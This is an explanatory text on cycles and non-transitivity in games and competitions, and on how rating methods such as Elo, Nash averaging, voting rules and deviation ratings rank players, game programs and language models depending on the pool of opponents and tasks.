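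The definition is very strict, because a single upset can merge many layers. Suppose a hundred players have a perfect ranking except that the weakest beats the strongest. The strongest still beats everyone in between, and each of them beats the weakest, so all one hundred share a layer. Cebra and Strang (2024), in *The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors*, cite a real case in Go, where some programs defeat a superhuman opponent but lose to human amateurs.

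### Nash clusters

Czarnecki and colleagues use a looser method, Nash clustering, to measure the shape of real games. It first finds a Nash equilibrium of the whole payoff matrix. The strategies with positive probability in that equilibrium form the first cluster. The method then removes them, solves for the equilibrium of what remains to get the second cluster, and repeats until no strategies are left. Earlier clusters contain stronger strategies, and the number of strategies in a cluster gives the width of the spinning top at that height.

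Adding a fourth strategy to rock-paper-scissors shows how clusters differ from layers. The new strategy, X, beats rock but loses to paper and scissors. An equal mix of rock, paper and scissors wins two games in three against X, so X is never played in equilibrium. The first cluster is therefore rock, paper and scissors, and the second is X alone. But X beats rock, rock beats scissors and scissors beats X, so a cycle spans both clusters. In a strictly layered game, all four strategies would have to be in the same layer.

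If each Nash cluster plays its best mix, an earlier cluster never does worse than even against a later one, because an equilibrium mix scores at least even against every strategy still in the table, including all those in later clusters. Individual strategies have no such guarantee, as X's wins over rock show. A diagram of Nash clusters can therefore look like a neat stack even if cycles connect its top to its bottom.

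Cluster size is also only an indirect measure of how many cycles there are. For example, an equilibrium may spread over several strategies that all draw with one another, and these form a wide cluster that contains no cycle.

### Experiments with sampled programs

Most games have far too many strategies to list, so Czarnecki and colleagues worked with samples. They generated 2,000 search programs per game and had about 1,000 left after removing duplicates. Omidshafiei, Tuyls and colleagues later reused the procedure and describe its steps in *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games* (2020). The programs use either alpha-beta search, which looks a fixed number of moves ahead, or Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates the value of a move from simulated continuations. Deeper search or more simulations make a program stronger, and different random seeds give a variety of programs at each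 strength. Repeating the procedure with the scores reversed, so that the programs search for ways to lose, adds the weak strategies at the bottom of the spinning top.

The programs' results against one another formed a payoff matrix for each game, and Nash clustering of that matrix showed the game's shape. Games that people play, such as tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Go on very small boards, were wide in the middle and narrow at both ends. Blotto and the Disc game did not have this shape. In Blotto, moving the same groups of troops to different battlefields changes which opponents a player beats without making the player any better. The Disc game is mElo's cyclic formula without the ratings, so it has no component that ranks players.

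Some games fit the spinning top better than others. One NeurIPS referee found that the fitted curve matched the data closely for a small version of Quoridor but poorly for AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program. Another pointed out that the bulge was low in some games and high in others. The experiments are therefore better evidence for a wide middle than for any particular shape.

Bertrand and colleagues, who include Czarnecki and Gidel, also tested their strength and consistency scores on these matrices. The largest component was transitive for Go and AlphaStar and cyclic for Blotto and Kuhn poker. This supports the contrast between the two groups of games, but it describes each game as a whole and does not show at which levels of strength the cycles occur.

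Czarnecki and colleagues also used the matrices to simulate training with populations of different sizes. In each run, new strategies had to do well against a fixed number of earlier ones. Small populations went in circles, but those above a certain size kept improving. In their reply to NeurIPS, the researchers said that the populations needed were much larger than those used in practice at the time. They also suggested that a program can start higher up the spinning top, and so need fewer opponents, if it uses search or begins by imitating human play. A NeurIPS referee found this idea fascinating but noted that nobody had tested it.

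Czarnecki and colleagues caution that the AlphaStar agents came from the system's own training and are not a sample of the ways to play StarCraft. Omidshafiei and colleagues examined 888 of these agents and found that the weakest groups were from early in training, so much of the range in strength reflects how long the agents had trained. Another group consisted mainly of "exploiters", which DeepMind had trained to attack the weaknesses of other agents. When the researchers removed the three weakest groups, they found a series of progressively stronger agents and one outlier that clearly beat several of the groups.

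### From a thousand programs to a whole game

Czarnecki and colleagues count more than 10^567 strategies even in tic-tac-toe. The number is so large because a strategy must specify a reply to everything the opponent might do. The player who moves second faces 9 possible openings, with 8 possible replies to each. Whichever replies that player chooses, the opponent's next move can lead to 63 situations, with 6 possible replies to each. There are therefore 8^9 × 6^63, or about 10^57, ways to plan just that player's first two moves.

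A sample can be tiny compared with the whole and still be accurate, as opinion polls show, but only if it is representative. A thousand strategies drawn at random from the 10^567 would not help much, because nearly all of them would play badly. The search programs cover a wide range of strengths, but they are all variations on two designs. They differ mainly in how far they search and in their random seeds, so the sample may miss whole styles of play.

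The sampling method may also have helped to produce the shape. Deeper search usually beats shallower search, which builds in a ranking. In a game as small as tic-tac-toe, programs that search deeply enough all play correctly, so they stop beating one another and the top becomes narrow. This is a real feature of tic-tac-toe, but it is weak evidence about Go on a full board, where no search gets near the end of the game. The lower half comes partly from programs that try to lose, and a NeurIPS referee questioned including them, since nobody would normally build one. The same referee doubted that search depth is a good stand-in for human skill, because a strong chess player may not look further ahead than a novice.

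Czarnecki and colleagues also ran some checks that did not rely on sampling. These avoid the problem for very simple games, but full-size chess and Go have far too many strategies for such checks.

The choice of programs can determine whether cycles appear. Omidshafiei and colleagues found no cycles among seven versions of AlphaGo. The cycle in Balduzzi and colleagues' table appears only because the table also includes Zen. When Omidshafiei and colleagues replaced AlphaGo with sampled search programs on a 3-by-3 board, they found a strongly cyclic structure. The smaller board makes it a different game, but they attribute the contrast to how the programs were chosen. AlphaGo's developers wanted strong programs and had no reason to look for varied ones.

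Small samples of players can hide cycles even in a purely cyclic game. *The Network HHD* (2020) gives the example of three players who each receive rock, paper or scissors at random. They form a cycle only if all three receive different throws, which happens in 6 of the 27 cases. In the other 21, their results look perfectly transitive.

Omidshafiei and colleagues call the choice of a representative sample an "important open problem". Their checks suggest that their results are fairly robust to which programs they include, though they want further tests on larger games. They also compared games by features such as the number of three-player cycles. Tic-tac-toe, Hex and Connect Four were similar to one another, but AlphaStar fell into a separate group. In AlphaStar's group, but not in games like Hex, the number of cyclic relations was strongly correlated with strength. Czarnecki and colleagues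 count all four games as spinning tops, so that label may cover games with quite different patterns of cycles.

We may not learn much about a game from its wide middle. Czarnecki and colleagues constructed an artificial game in which each strategy has a random amount of skill and each pairing has a random advantage for one side. This game also has the shape of a spinning top. Most of its strategies have middling skill, so most close pairings are between them, and a random advantage can reverse the result only when the pairing is close.

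The number of cycles at each level depends heavily on the number of strategies there. Suppose there are 100 strategies of middling strength and 10 strong ones, and that coin flips decide who beats whom within each group. Any three strategies from the same group then have a one-in-four chance of forming a cycle. The middle group has 161,700 trios and about 40,000 cycles, while the strong group has 120 trios and about 30 cycles. The shape is much wider in the middle even though three strong strategies are just as likely to form a cycle as three middling ones. That likelihood matters more than the number of cycles when judging whether a ranking of the strong strategies is reliable.

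It is also unclear where humans belong on the spinning top. Its height runs from programs that try to lose up to nearly perfect play. People normally try to win, so even a beginner may be well above the bottom, and the widest part need not be at the middle of the human range. Game records avoid this problem because they come from human players. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) and *JiangJun* (2023) report spinning tops in human records of chess and xiangqi (Chinese chess).

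### Near-equals at the top

Cycles could matter more at the top of a competitive field even if the cyclic component is smaller there. Players chosen at random usually have very different ratings, so the higher-rated player wins most of their games. Elite tournaments select players who are nearly equal, so a small cyclic term can reverse who is the favourite. Suppose the typical gap in a chess club is 300 Elo points and the typical cyclic term is 60. Style will rarely change who is the favourite. If the typical gap among elite players is 20 points and the cyclic term is 30, style will often do so, although the cyclic term is half as large.

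Which effect is stronger depends on whether the gaps between ratings shrink faster than the cyclic terms. Cebra and Strang (2022), in *Similarity Suppresses Cyclicity*, argue that the cyclic terms usually shrink faster when competitors resemble one another. Their model describes each player by a set of traits, such as caution or a taste for certain openings, and assumes that small changes in these traits have small, smooth effects on results. Among similar players, rating gaps are then roughly proportional to the distance between their traits, and cyclic terms to the square of that distance. Halving the distance roughly halves the gaps but cuts the cyclic terms to about a quarter, so the ranking becomes more consistent even though the games get closer.

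Cebra and Strang's later paper describes an exception, in which players gather around a point where no small change in their traits would give them an advantage over the others. Rating gaps there also shrink with the square of the distance between players, so the cyclic share of the results need not fall as they become more alike. Elite players who have made every small improvement they can find might be close to such a point.

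Simulations show both outcomes. Cebra and Strang simulated evolving populations in which more successful players left more offspring, with small random changes in their traits. In one game with four traits, results among the first generation were entirely cyclic, but the cyclic share fell to 6 percent as the players became more alike. They also simulated chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. The cyclic share in chicken settled at about 10 percent, but stayed at about 40 percent when offspring differed ten times as much from their parents.

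Cebra and Strang say that their theory cannot explain hierarchy among diverse competitors, or in games where a small change in strategy can have an abrupt effect. Both limits matter when comparing programs with humans, because a program and a grandmaster can have the same rating and play very differently, and in chess or Go a single changed move can turn a win into a loss.

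## Cycles in the records of human players

A scale from beginner to champion makes sense only if the players on it can be roughly ordered by who usually beats whom. If club players usually beat grandmasters, who usually beat masters, who usually beat club players, there would be no human range for a program to enter or leave. Records of human games can be used to test for such cycles without relying on sampled programs, but most pairs of players never meet, and those that do often play only a few games.

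### Chess players grouped by rating

In *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, Ricky Sanjaya, Jun Wang and Yaodong Yang looked for the spinning top in human chess. They collected more than a billion games from two websites, Lichess and the Free Internet Chess Server (FICS), but analyzed far fewer. They took 120,000 Lichess games from each month, or about 1.44 million for a full year, because the earliest month had little more than 120,000.

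They divided the rating scale into 1,500 narrow bins and treated each bin as one player, so each of their "strategies" is a range of ratings rather than a person. To compare two bins, they averaged the results separately for the games in which each bin had White, then took the mean of the two averages. Where they found no games, they used the result that Elo's formula predicts.

They then measured the size of the Nash clusters and counted the three-player cycles that pass through each bin. Both peaked at ratings between 1300 and 1700 in every year of Lichess data from 2013 to 2020, and in the FICS games from 2019. The largest clusters contained between 25 and just over 50 bins. The shape was the same when they measured a bin's strength by its win rate instead of its rating. Simulated training on the same tables converged once the population reached 50 bins. They count this as further support,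 but any errors in the tables would also affect this result.

Filling the table's gaps with Elo's formula is a serious problem, because the formula never produces a cycle and most of the table must come from it. The 1,500 bins make about 1.1 million pairings, or 2.2 million counting colours separately, which is more than the number of games in a year's sample. Websites also match players with similar ratings, so the games are concentrated in those pairings.

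Filling missing entries from the formula can create cycles as well as hide them. In an example with bins at 1500, 1520 and 1540, the formula supplies every entry except one, which comes from a real game that the 1500 player wins as White against the 1540 player. The study counts a win as 1 and a loss as −1, so that direction scores 1 for the lower bin. The formula gives −0.11 for the other direction, so the average is about 0.44. The 1500 bin now "beats" the 1540 bin, and one game has created a cycle. If 50 correctly ordered bins lay between the two players, the same upset would create 50 cycles.

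Sanjaya and colleagues explain that with fewer, wider bins, the formula would fill most of the table and the spinning top would not be visible. But narrower bins leave fewer games in each cell, so luck has more influence. They list the formula as a limitation, but only because Lichess uses a slightly different rating system.

### How luck produces cycles

Suppose three players of exactly equal skill play ten games per pairing, with no draws. Each pairing ends 5–5 about a quarter of the time, and otherwise one player leads. The three leads form a cycle by chance about 11 percent of the time. With eleven games per pairing, ties are impossible and the figure rises to 25 percent. Even with 1,000 games per pairing, a cycle appears about 23 percent of the time, because one player in each pairing is nearly always ahead, if only by 505 to 495.

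Lopsided cycles are rarer, but anyone who searches enough trios will find them. The three equal players form a cycle in which every pairing ends 7–3 or more lopsided about 1 percent of the time. Ten equal players make 120 trios, so one such cycle among them would be unsurprising.

Luck can also create cycles among players of different strengths. If A beats B 73 percent of the time, B beats C 73 percent and A beats C 88 percent, the results are additive. But if each pair plays only once, a cycle appears 13 percent of the time.

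A proper test compares the record with what a pure ranking would produce. Researchers can fit additive ratings, simulate the same schedule many times, and check whether the real results contain more cycles than almost all of the simulated ones. They can also add a term for a particular pairing and test whether it differs from zero by more than chance would explain. A third option is to check whether such terms help predict games the model has not seen, as they should if they reflect a real counter-relationship rather than a lucky streak.

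The direction of the cycles also helps distinguish a real counter-relationship from luck. If the log-odds of each result are proportional to the difference in ratings and each pair plays once, a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A is exactly as likely as its reverse, whatever the three ratings are. Luck therefore produces both cycles equally often on average, while a real counter-relationship makes one more common.

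### What the chess and xiangqi tables show

Sanjaya and colleagues report no comparison with simulated additive players. Such a comparison would keep their games and ratings, replace each result with a random one drawn from Elo's formula, and rebuild the table. It might well produce a similar bulge, because the number of players also peaks between 1300 and 1700. The table therefore has the most real games in that range, and the most chances for a single upset to create cycles.

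More data would reduce this noise, which can create false cycles in a table of rating bins, but averaging the players in each bin would still hide real cycles between people. If the players in each bin were divided equally among three styles that beat one another in a ring, any two bins would be nearly even on average, even though many of their members would form cycles.

Sanjaya and colleagues also suggest that dense cycles slow people's progress. They point out that players are most numerous at the ratings where cycles peak, and cite forum posts from people stuck at around 1500 or 1600. They think players at this level improve slowly because they face many counter-strategies and must learn to beat all of them. But the researchers left tracking players' ratings over time to future work, and the number of players at each rating doesn't measure how fast they improve. Players could also cluster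 near 1500 because most distributions of ability bunch in the middle and Lichess starts newcomers at that rating. A better test would be to follow players with equal ratings and similar amounts of practice, and see whether those who face more real counter-relationships improve more slowly.

Wang and Yang later applied the method to xiangqi with other colleagues in *JiangJun*. They used just over 10,000 human games from the website PlayOK and again filled the gaps with Elo's formula. The Nash clusters were largest at intermediate ratings, and cycles were most common among bins with average win rates between 0.4 and 0.6.

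Part of that second pattern is arithmetic, because bins with middling win rates can belong to more cycles in any game. A three-player cycle that includes a given bin must also include one opponent the bin beats and one it loses to. A bin that beats 50 of 100 opponents can therefore belong to at most 50 × 50 = 2,500 cycles, while one that beats 90 can belong to at most 90 × 10 = 900.

The xiangqi researchers do not test their human cycles against chance either. They also describe a cycle among three versions of a program, in which one version beat another 54 percent of the time over at least 100 games. If two programs were equally strong, a given one would still win at least 54 games in about a quarter of 100-game matches.

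### Tests in sport

Sports records name the players, so researchers can study particular rivalries instead of averages over rating bins. In professional tennis, *Capturing Intransitive Dominance in Tennis Forecasting* counts trios of two players and an opponent they have both faced. By head-to-head record, 12.4 percent of the men's trios and 13.9 percent of the women's are cycles. The paper calls cyclic dominance common, but these figures are close to the 13 percent in the additive example above, where each pair plays once. The women's figure could also be higher simply because the women were more evenly matched, since luck reverses close pairings more often.

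*Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025) uses a better test, predicting matches that the researchers had set aside. They compared additive ratings with a model that allows cycles:

| Records | Players | Pairs who had met | Correct with additive ratings | Correct with cycles allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men's tennis, 2000–2018 | 723 | 6.4 percent | 65.8 percent | 65.2 percent |
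| Professional StarCraft II | 1,958 | 1.9 percent | 71.3 percent | 76.6 percent |

The researchers suggest that tennis professionals have to be well-rounded because opponents quickly find and exploit a weakness. They expect more cycles at lower levels, where a player may have a strong serve and little else, but they did not test this. StarCraft players choose among units that counter one another.

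The StarCraft result is good evidence that additive ratings are incomplete, but less clear evidence of cycles. The researchers report that 70 percent of trios violate transitivity, but they count any trio in which one player does at least as well against the stronger of the other two as against the weaker. The players in such a trio can still have a consistent order. The model also doesn't account for when games were played. A player who lost to one rival as a novice and beat an equally good rival two years later would appear to have a counter-relationship with each.

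The tennis result does not rule out cycles either, because a model can miss a small cycle and still be almost as accurate overall. *A Generalized Model for Multidimensional Intransitivity* (2024) gives a constructed example in which getting two of eight relationships wrong lowers average accuracy by only about two percentage points.

Baseball gives more games per pairing. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (Spearing, Tawn and colleagues, 2021) covers nine seasons of the American League, in which teams from the same division meet about 20 times a year. The model adds a term for each pairing to the teams' ratings, but limits these terms to a few distinct values to avoid fitting noise. The researchers fitted the model to a random 70 percent of each season's games and predicted the rest, repeating this with 100 splits.

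The pairing terms improved predictions in all nine seasons. Coin-tossing receives a prediction penalty of 0.693, while additive ratings averaged about 0.676 and the new model about 0.646. Baseball remained hard to predict, but the new model's improvement over coin-tossing was 2.8 times that of additive ratings. Two earlier models that also allow cycles did only about as well as additive ratings, so the result depends on how a model represents cycles.

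In 2018, Baltimore won 11 of its 19 games against the higher-ranked Tampa Bay. Spearing and colleagues estimate that Baltimore had an extra advantage of about 135 Elo points in this pairing, with a plausible range of roughly 60 to 210. However, baseball teams usually play one another several days in a row, and a random split can put one game of a series in the training data and the next in the test data. A team with injured players would then seem to have a persistent weakness against that week's opponent. Training on earlier games and testing on later ones would reduce this problem.

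The longest record covers 401 Dutch league matches among Feyenoord, PSV and Ajax between 1956 and 2023. Van Ours (2024) analysed it in *Non-Transitive Patterns in Long-Term Football Rivalries*, using a model that gives each club a quality score and adds one extra term for matches between Feyenoord and PSV. With three clubs, a single term is enough to capture any departure from additivity.

| Period | Feyenoord's points lead over PSV | PSV's over Ajax | Ajax's over Feyenoord | Extra term (standard error) |
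|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956–1990 | 21 | −21 | 6 | 0.08 (0.40) |
| 1990–2023 | 3 | 30 | 90 | 1.36 (0.42) |

From 1990 onwards the extra term is more than three times its standard error, so the results are very unlikely to be additive. The evidence for the cycle itself is much weaker, because Feyenoord leads PSV by only three points over 33 seasons, and turning one of its wins into a draw would erase that lead. In the fitted model, Feyenoord's extra advantage almost exactly cancels PSV's higher quality, so the two clubs are about level.

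There is also reason for caution because the pattern appears only in the second half of the record, which Van Ours divided roughly in two, and is weaker in Portugal. There, Porto led both Benfica and Sporting over 25 seasons and Benfica led Sporting, so the clubs had a clear order. Still, the Dutch results kept departing from additivity in the same direction for decades while players and coaches changed. Van Ours cannot identify the cause but suspects that each club has a lasting style of play. He attributes short cycles, such as the one at the 1994 World Cup, to luck. In that tournament, Ireland beat Italy, Italy beat Norway, Norway beat Mexico and Mexico beat Ireland.

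In some games, players choose options, such as decks, that counter one another. Lin (2025), in *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence*, builds separate tables of ratings and counters for Hearthstone and for Age of Empires II, a strategy video game. A cycle among decks need not become a cycle among players, because players can change decks. If three equally skilled players each choose at random among three decks that beat one another in a ring, every pairing of players is even. The players form a cycle only if each tends to play a different deck.

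### How wide the cycles are

A cycle damages a ranking more when its members' ratings are further apart. A cycle among players rated 1500, 1520 and 1540 puts only 40 points of the scale in doubt. In a cycle among players rated 1200, 1600 and 2000, the 1200 player would have to be the favourite against the 2000 player, even though the Elo ratings imply odds of 100 to 1 in the other direction.

The best human evidence comes from competitors of similar strength. In Spearing and colleagues' model, the standard deviation of team strength in the American League was about 29 Elo points in 2012, the most even season, and 98 in 2018, the least even. In such a league, a 135-point advantage specific to one pairing can easily make the lower-rated team the favourite. But AI Impacts' human range in chess is more than 2,000 points wide, and there the same advantage could change the favourite only between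 players with fairly close ratings. The human records therefore give good reason to doubt the exact order of similar players, but little reason to doubt that masters are better than beginners.

The chess and xiangqi tables can neither confirm nor rule out cycles among players with widely different ratings, because Elo's formula supplies most of the results between such players. Sanjaya and colleagues also plot each Nash cluster at the average rating of its bins, which hides how far apart those bins are. A direct test would need many repeated games between the same people, rated hundreds of points apart, because a single upset could be luck. Websites and tournaments rarely arrange such games.

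## How a rating depends on the opponents and tasks in the pool

When results are not additive, ratings depend on the schedule. They also depend on who is in the pool, even if everyone plays everyone else equally often. The gap between the average ratings of two players i and j is the average of L(i, k) − L(j, k) over every opponent k, where L again stands for log-odds. When results are additive, this difference is the same for every opponent. Otherwise, adding or removing opponents can change the gap and sometimes the players' order.

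### Adding a copy of a player

Balduzzi and colleagues give an example with three players in a ring. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 99 percent of the time, or with log-odds of 4.6. Every player's average is zero. Now suppose that a second copy of C joins, perhaps the same program under another name:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against the copy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
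| A | 0 | 4.6 | −4.6 | −4.6 | −1.15 |
| B | −4.6 | 0 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 1.15 |
| C | 4.6 | −4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy of C | 4.6 | −4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding a copy of C changes nobody's play, but A now meets its hardest opponent twice and B meets its easiest opponent twice. B's rating is now 2.3 log-odds units above A's, or 400 Elo points, which should make B a 10-to-1 favourite, yet A beats B 99 percent of the time. Elo ratings fitted to total scores change less, but they still put B about 180 points above A. Adding a copy of A instead would put C on top, and adding a copy of B would put A on top.

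Adding copies of an agent to the pool can distort ratings even when there is no cycle. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) considers a case where A beats B 55 percent of the time, B beats C 52 percent of the time and A beats C 90 percent of the time. With one of each in the pool, Elo gives A about a 78 percent chance of beating C. With ten copies of B, that chance drops to a little over 60 percent, because A and C now play nearly all their games against B and both win close to half of them.

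Pools of programs often contain near-copies, like the versions of AlphaGo discussed earlier, since developers test many versions of the same program.

### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues propose to weight opponents by a Nash equilibrium instead of counting them all equally. Imagine two people who each choose a mix of players from the pool. Each person's payoff is the average log-odds of their own mix against the other's. In equilibrium, both can use a mix that no player in the pool beats on average. There may be several such mixes, so the method takes the most even one (the one with the highest entropy), and Balduzzi and colleagues prove that there is only one of these. If p(k) is the weight of player k in this mix, player i's Nash average is

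p(1)L(i, 1) + p(2)L(i, 2) + … + p(n)L(i, n)

In the ring of three, each player has a weight of one third and a Nash average of zero. When the copy of C joins, A and B keep their thirds, while C and its copy get a sixth each. A's Nash average is then 4.6/3 − 4.6/6 − 4.6/6, which is still zero, and so are the others'.

Balduzzi and colleagues prove that, under this method, exact copies of a player always share the original's weight and change nobody's rating. They also prove what happens in two extreme cases. If results are additive, the best player gets all the weight, and everyone else's rating is their deficit against that player. If everybody's average log-odds are zero, as in the ring, all the weights are equal and everyone ties. There is no simple formula for the cases in between, but a computer can solve them by linear programming.

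Ties for first place are common because every player with a positive weight has a Nash average of exactly zero, the highest possible. In the cycle of three Go programs, all three tie, with weights of about 79 percent for the value-net version, 7 percent for the policy-net version and 14 percent for Zen.

Nash averaging can also hide large differences below first place. In the earlier case, A beats both B and C 55 percent of the time, and B beats C 95 percent of the time. Unlike Elo, Nash averaging correctly puts A first, but it also gives A all the weight. B and C are then rated only on their results against A, which are equal, so they tie for second even though B nearly always beats C.

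### From opponents to tasks

A benchmark is a pool of tasks, and an average score depends on the tasks in it. Balduzzi and colleagues illustrate this with three agents whose order reverses when someone adds a slight variant of a task that is already there:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average | Variant of task 3 | New average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 89 | 93 | 76 | 86 | 77 | 83.75 |
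| B | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 | 84 | 84.75 |
| C | 79 | 74 | 99 | 84 | 98 | 87.5 |

In Nash averaging, one side chooses a mix of agents to get a high score while the other chooses a mix of tasks to keep the score low. In this example, the equilibrium puts about 70 percent of the weight on task 1 and 30 percent on task 3. A and C tie at 85.06 and B gets 85, with or without the variant. The theorem covers only exact copies, but the near-copy makes no difference here either.

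### Humans and programs on Atari

In 2018, Balduzzi and colleagues used this method to reconsider a well-known comparison of programs with humans on the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari video games for testing learning programs. They took published scores for 20 agents on 54 games. One of the agents was a human baseline, another moved at random, and a few programs appeared more than once. They rescaled each game's scores to run from 0 to 1 because games award points on very different scales.

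On a plain average over the 54 games, the human scored 0.47 and came eighth, while the best program scored 0.755. The equilibrium gave weight to only five games: Double Dunk (32 percent), Centipede (29), Private Eye (22), Asterix (13) and Montezuma's Revenge (about 5). With these weights, the human and four programs tied for first at 0.354. Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that programs might not yet have surpassed humans on Atari, and that the collection had too many games that suited the programs of the time.

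This tie shows that no program outscored the human under one particular weighting of the games. The same would be true if all the weight went to a single game at which the human was best. The actual result is more interesting only because the weights were the hardest for the pool as a whole, and nobody chose them to favour the human. Agents with positive weight always tie, so the tie does not mean that the human and the four programs were equally good at Atari.

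In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 exceeded the human baseline in all 57 games of the usual collection. Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, put Agent57 and other newer programs in a table with the human and rescaled the scores in the same way. Agent57 scored 0.355 on Centipede, compared with the human's 0.009, and 0.998 on Double Dunk, compared with the human's 0.052. These two games had carried about 60 percent of the weight in 2018. The human's scores look low partly because the best program in the pool now sets the top of each scale.

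Researchers have repeated the weighting at least twice. Lanctot and colleagues began with eight programs, and four tied for first. When they added the human and a random player, the human joined the tie and one of the programs dropped out of it. In each version, only four games had any weight, and Breakout was the only game in both sets. In the larger pool, Montezuma's Revenge and Breakout had 79 percent of the weight between them.

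In the 2025 table of 20 agents, the human came eighteenth on a plain average. Marris and colleagues first used a version of their method that matches Nash averaging, and four agents tied for first. They then used a three-player version, which favours games that separate the agents. Agent57, MuZero and a version of R2D2, another DeepMind program, tied for first, and the human came seventh. Marris and colleagues suggest that the plain average includes many games that reward fast reflexes, while the human still does relatively well on some games that programs find hard. Changing the weights still raises the human's rank a great deal, but no longer produces a tie for first against these newer programs.

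### Objections to equilibrium weights

A tiny change in the results can cause a large change in Nash averages. Balduzzi and colleagues give an example in which, in effect, A beats B and B beats C 82 percent of the time, while C beats A 50.5 percent of the time. This is a cycle, so all three tie. If A instead beats C 50.5 percent of the time, A beats everybody and gets all the weight. C is still almost level with A, but B falls about 260 Elo points behind, even though B beats C as often as before. It would take tens of thousands of games to establish whether A or C is the favourite.

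Balduzzi and colleagues prove a limited kind of stability. If no log-odds in the table change by more than some amount, no player can beat the old equilibrium mix by more than that amount. This guarantee does not cover the ratings of individual players, which are what most people want to know. Smoother versions of the equilibrium exist, but duplicate entries in the pool can affect them.

Another problem is that Nash averaging weights tasks as an adversary would. Lanctot and colleagues applied it to AgentBench, a set of eight tasks on which 25 language models act as agents. GPT-4 came first on every task except online shopping. Nash averaging put 86.5 percent of the weight on online shopping, the rest on the household task, and none on the other six, so GPT-4 tied with the older GPT-3.5-turbo. These weights suit someone who wants a worst-case guarantee, but they are a strange basis for a general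 ranking. Balduzzi and colleagues accept that the weights may be too harsh for some purposes.

Lanctot and colleagues also point out that repetition may be deliberate. If a benchmark has ten coding tasks and one poetry task because its users need code ten times as often, a method that ignores copies loses useful information. The scores alone are not enough to tell whether someone included ten similar tasks by accident or because those tasks matter more.

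No weighting can make up for missing tasks or opponents. If every task in the pool tests reflexes, the equilibrium will be a mix of reflex tests. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge this and expect the method to work best with a varied pool.

### Tasks as voters

Lanctot and colleagues prefer to treat each task as a voter who ranks the agents. Only the order within each task matters, so scores don't need a common scale. Nash averaging does need one; on the raw Atari scores, for example, it would put all its weight on Skiing, where every agent scores below −10,000.

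In their main example, three agents compete in five events. C finishes ahead of A in three events and ahead of B in three, while A finishes ahead of B in four. C is therefore a *Condorcet winner*, an agent that beats each of the others in a majority of events. But A and C each have six pairwise wins in total, so Elo gives them the same rating.

Voting methods differ in how they use such results. The Borda count awards points for each place in each ranking, and A and C tie under it too. Copeland's method counts how many rivals an agent beats by a majority, so it puts C first. *Maximal lotteries* finds an equilibrium of a table, as Nash averaging does, but the table contains vote margins instead of scores. Each margin is the number of votes for one agent over another, minus the votes the other way. To get a full ranking, Lanctot and colleagues remove the winners and repeat, much as Nash clustering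 does.

Adding near-copies of an agent can change who wins under Borda or Copeland, but not under maximal lotteries, ranked pairs or Schulze. Ranked pairs and Schulze settle cycles by comparing the strengths of majorities.

On Atari, all nine methods that Lanctot and colleagues tried ranked Rainbow first among the original eight programs. Adding the human and the random player barely changed the order of those eight, but the human's own rank varied from method to method, so voting did not settle how the human compared with the programs.

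They also tested predictions on records of 31,049 games of Diplomacy, a seven-player negotiation game, played by 52,958 people. Copeland's method predicted the finishing order in held-out games better than Elo did, and Borda predicted it worse than Elo did.

Voting ignores the size of a lead, so a narrow win on a task counts as much as a wide one. It also counts a copied task as another voter. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* that this makes voting unsuitable for open rankings, where anyone can submit the same question many times.

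### Equilibria with more than two players

Nash equilibria are much harder to use when a game has three or more players or when the players' interests are not directly opposed. Such games may have many equilibria that give different ratings, and finding even one can be impractical. Marris, Lanctot and colleagues (2022), in *Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria*, therefore use a *coarse correlated equilibrium*. A hypothetical referee draws a combination of strategies, one for each player, from a known list of probabilities. The list is an equilibrium if no player would gain by deciding in advance to ignore the referee and always use one strategy. A strategy's rating is its average payoff when the referee assigns it. In a two-player zero-sum game, the equilibrium with the most evenly spread probabilities gives the same ratings as Nash averaging.

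In the 2018–19 season of football's Premier League, Liverpool did well against every club except Manchester City, but City only drew with Chelsea, Leicester, Crystal Palace and Newcastle. Chelsea beat Crystal Palace, Crystal Palace beat Leicester, and Leicester beat Chelsea. The method gave the clubs linked by these results equal top ratings, including some from the middle of the league table. Those ratings are correct if the win rates reflect how the clubs would fare over many matches. But two clubs meet only twice a season, so luck could easily have produced the cycle.

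These ratings can still change when someone adds copies to a game with more than two players. Deviation ratings, introduced in 2025, solve this problem. They measure how much a player would gain, on average, by always using a given strategy instead of following the referee. The method sets the referee's probabilities to make the largest of these gains as small as possible, fixes the ratings of the strategies that reach that limit, and repeats the process for the rest. Every rating is zero or negative. Marris and colleagues prove that the ratings always exist, are unique, and do not change when copies are added. A strategy that does at least as well as another in every situation never gets a lower rating.

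With a third player, an evaluation no longer has to pick the tasks on which agents do worst. In this version, two players each choose a language model and the third chooses a task. Each of the first two players receives their own model's score on the task minus the other model's score. The third player receives the absolute difference between the two scores, so choosing a task that every model fails or every model passes earns them nothing.

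Marris and colleagues applied this to August 2024 results on LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o tied for first. Each was strong on a different task, such as generating code for Claude and summarising for Gemini. Averages and Elo both ranked these models, but the order depended on how many tasks of each kind the benchmark included.

### Copies and cycles in rankings of language models

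The voters in Chatbot Arena also write the prompts, so its pool consists of prompts as well as models. Liu and colleagues tested how repeated prompts affect a ranking. They took 500 prompts and the answers of 17 models, and had Gemini 1.5 Pro judge every pair of answers. They then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro had done badly. With 250 copies, Gemini 1.5 Pro fell well down the Elo ranking. In their equilibrium rankings, which treat two models and a prompt as the three players in a game, it stayed first even with 500 copies.

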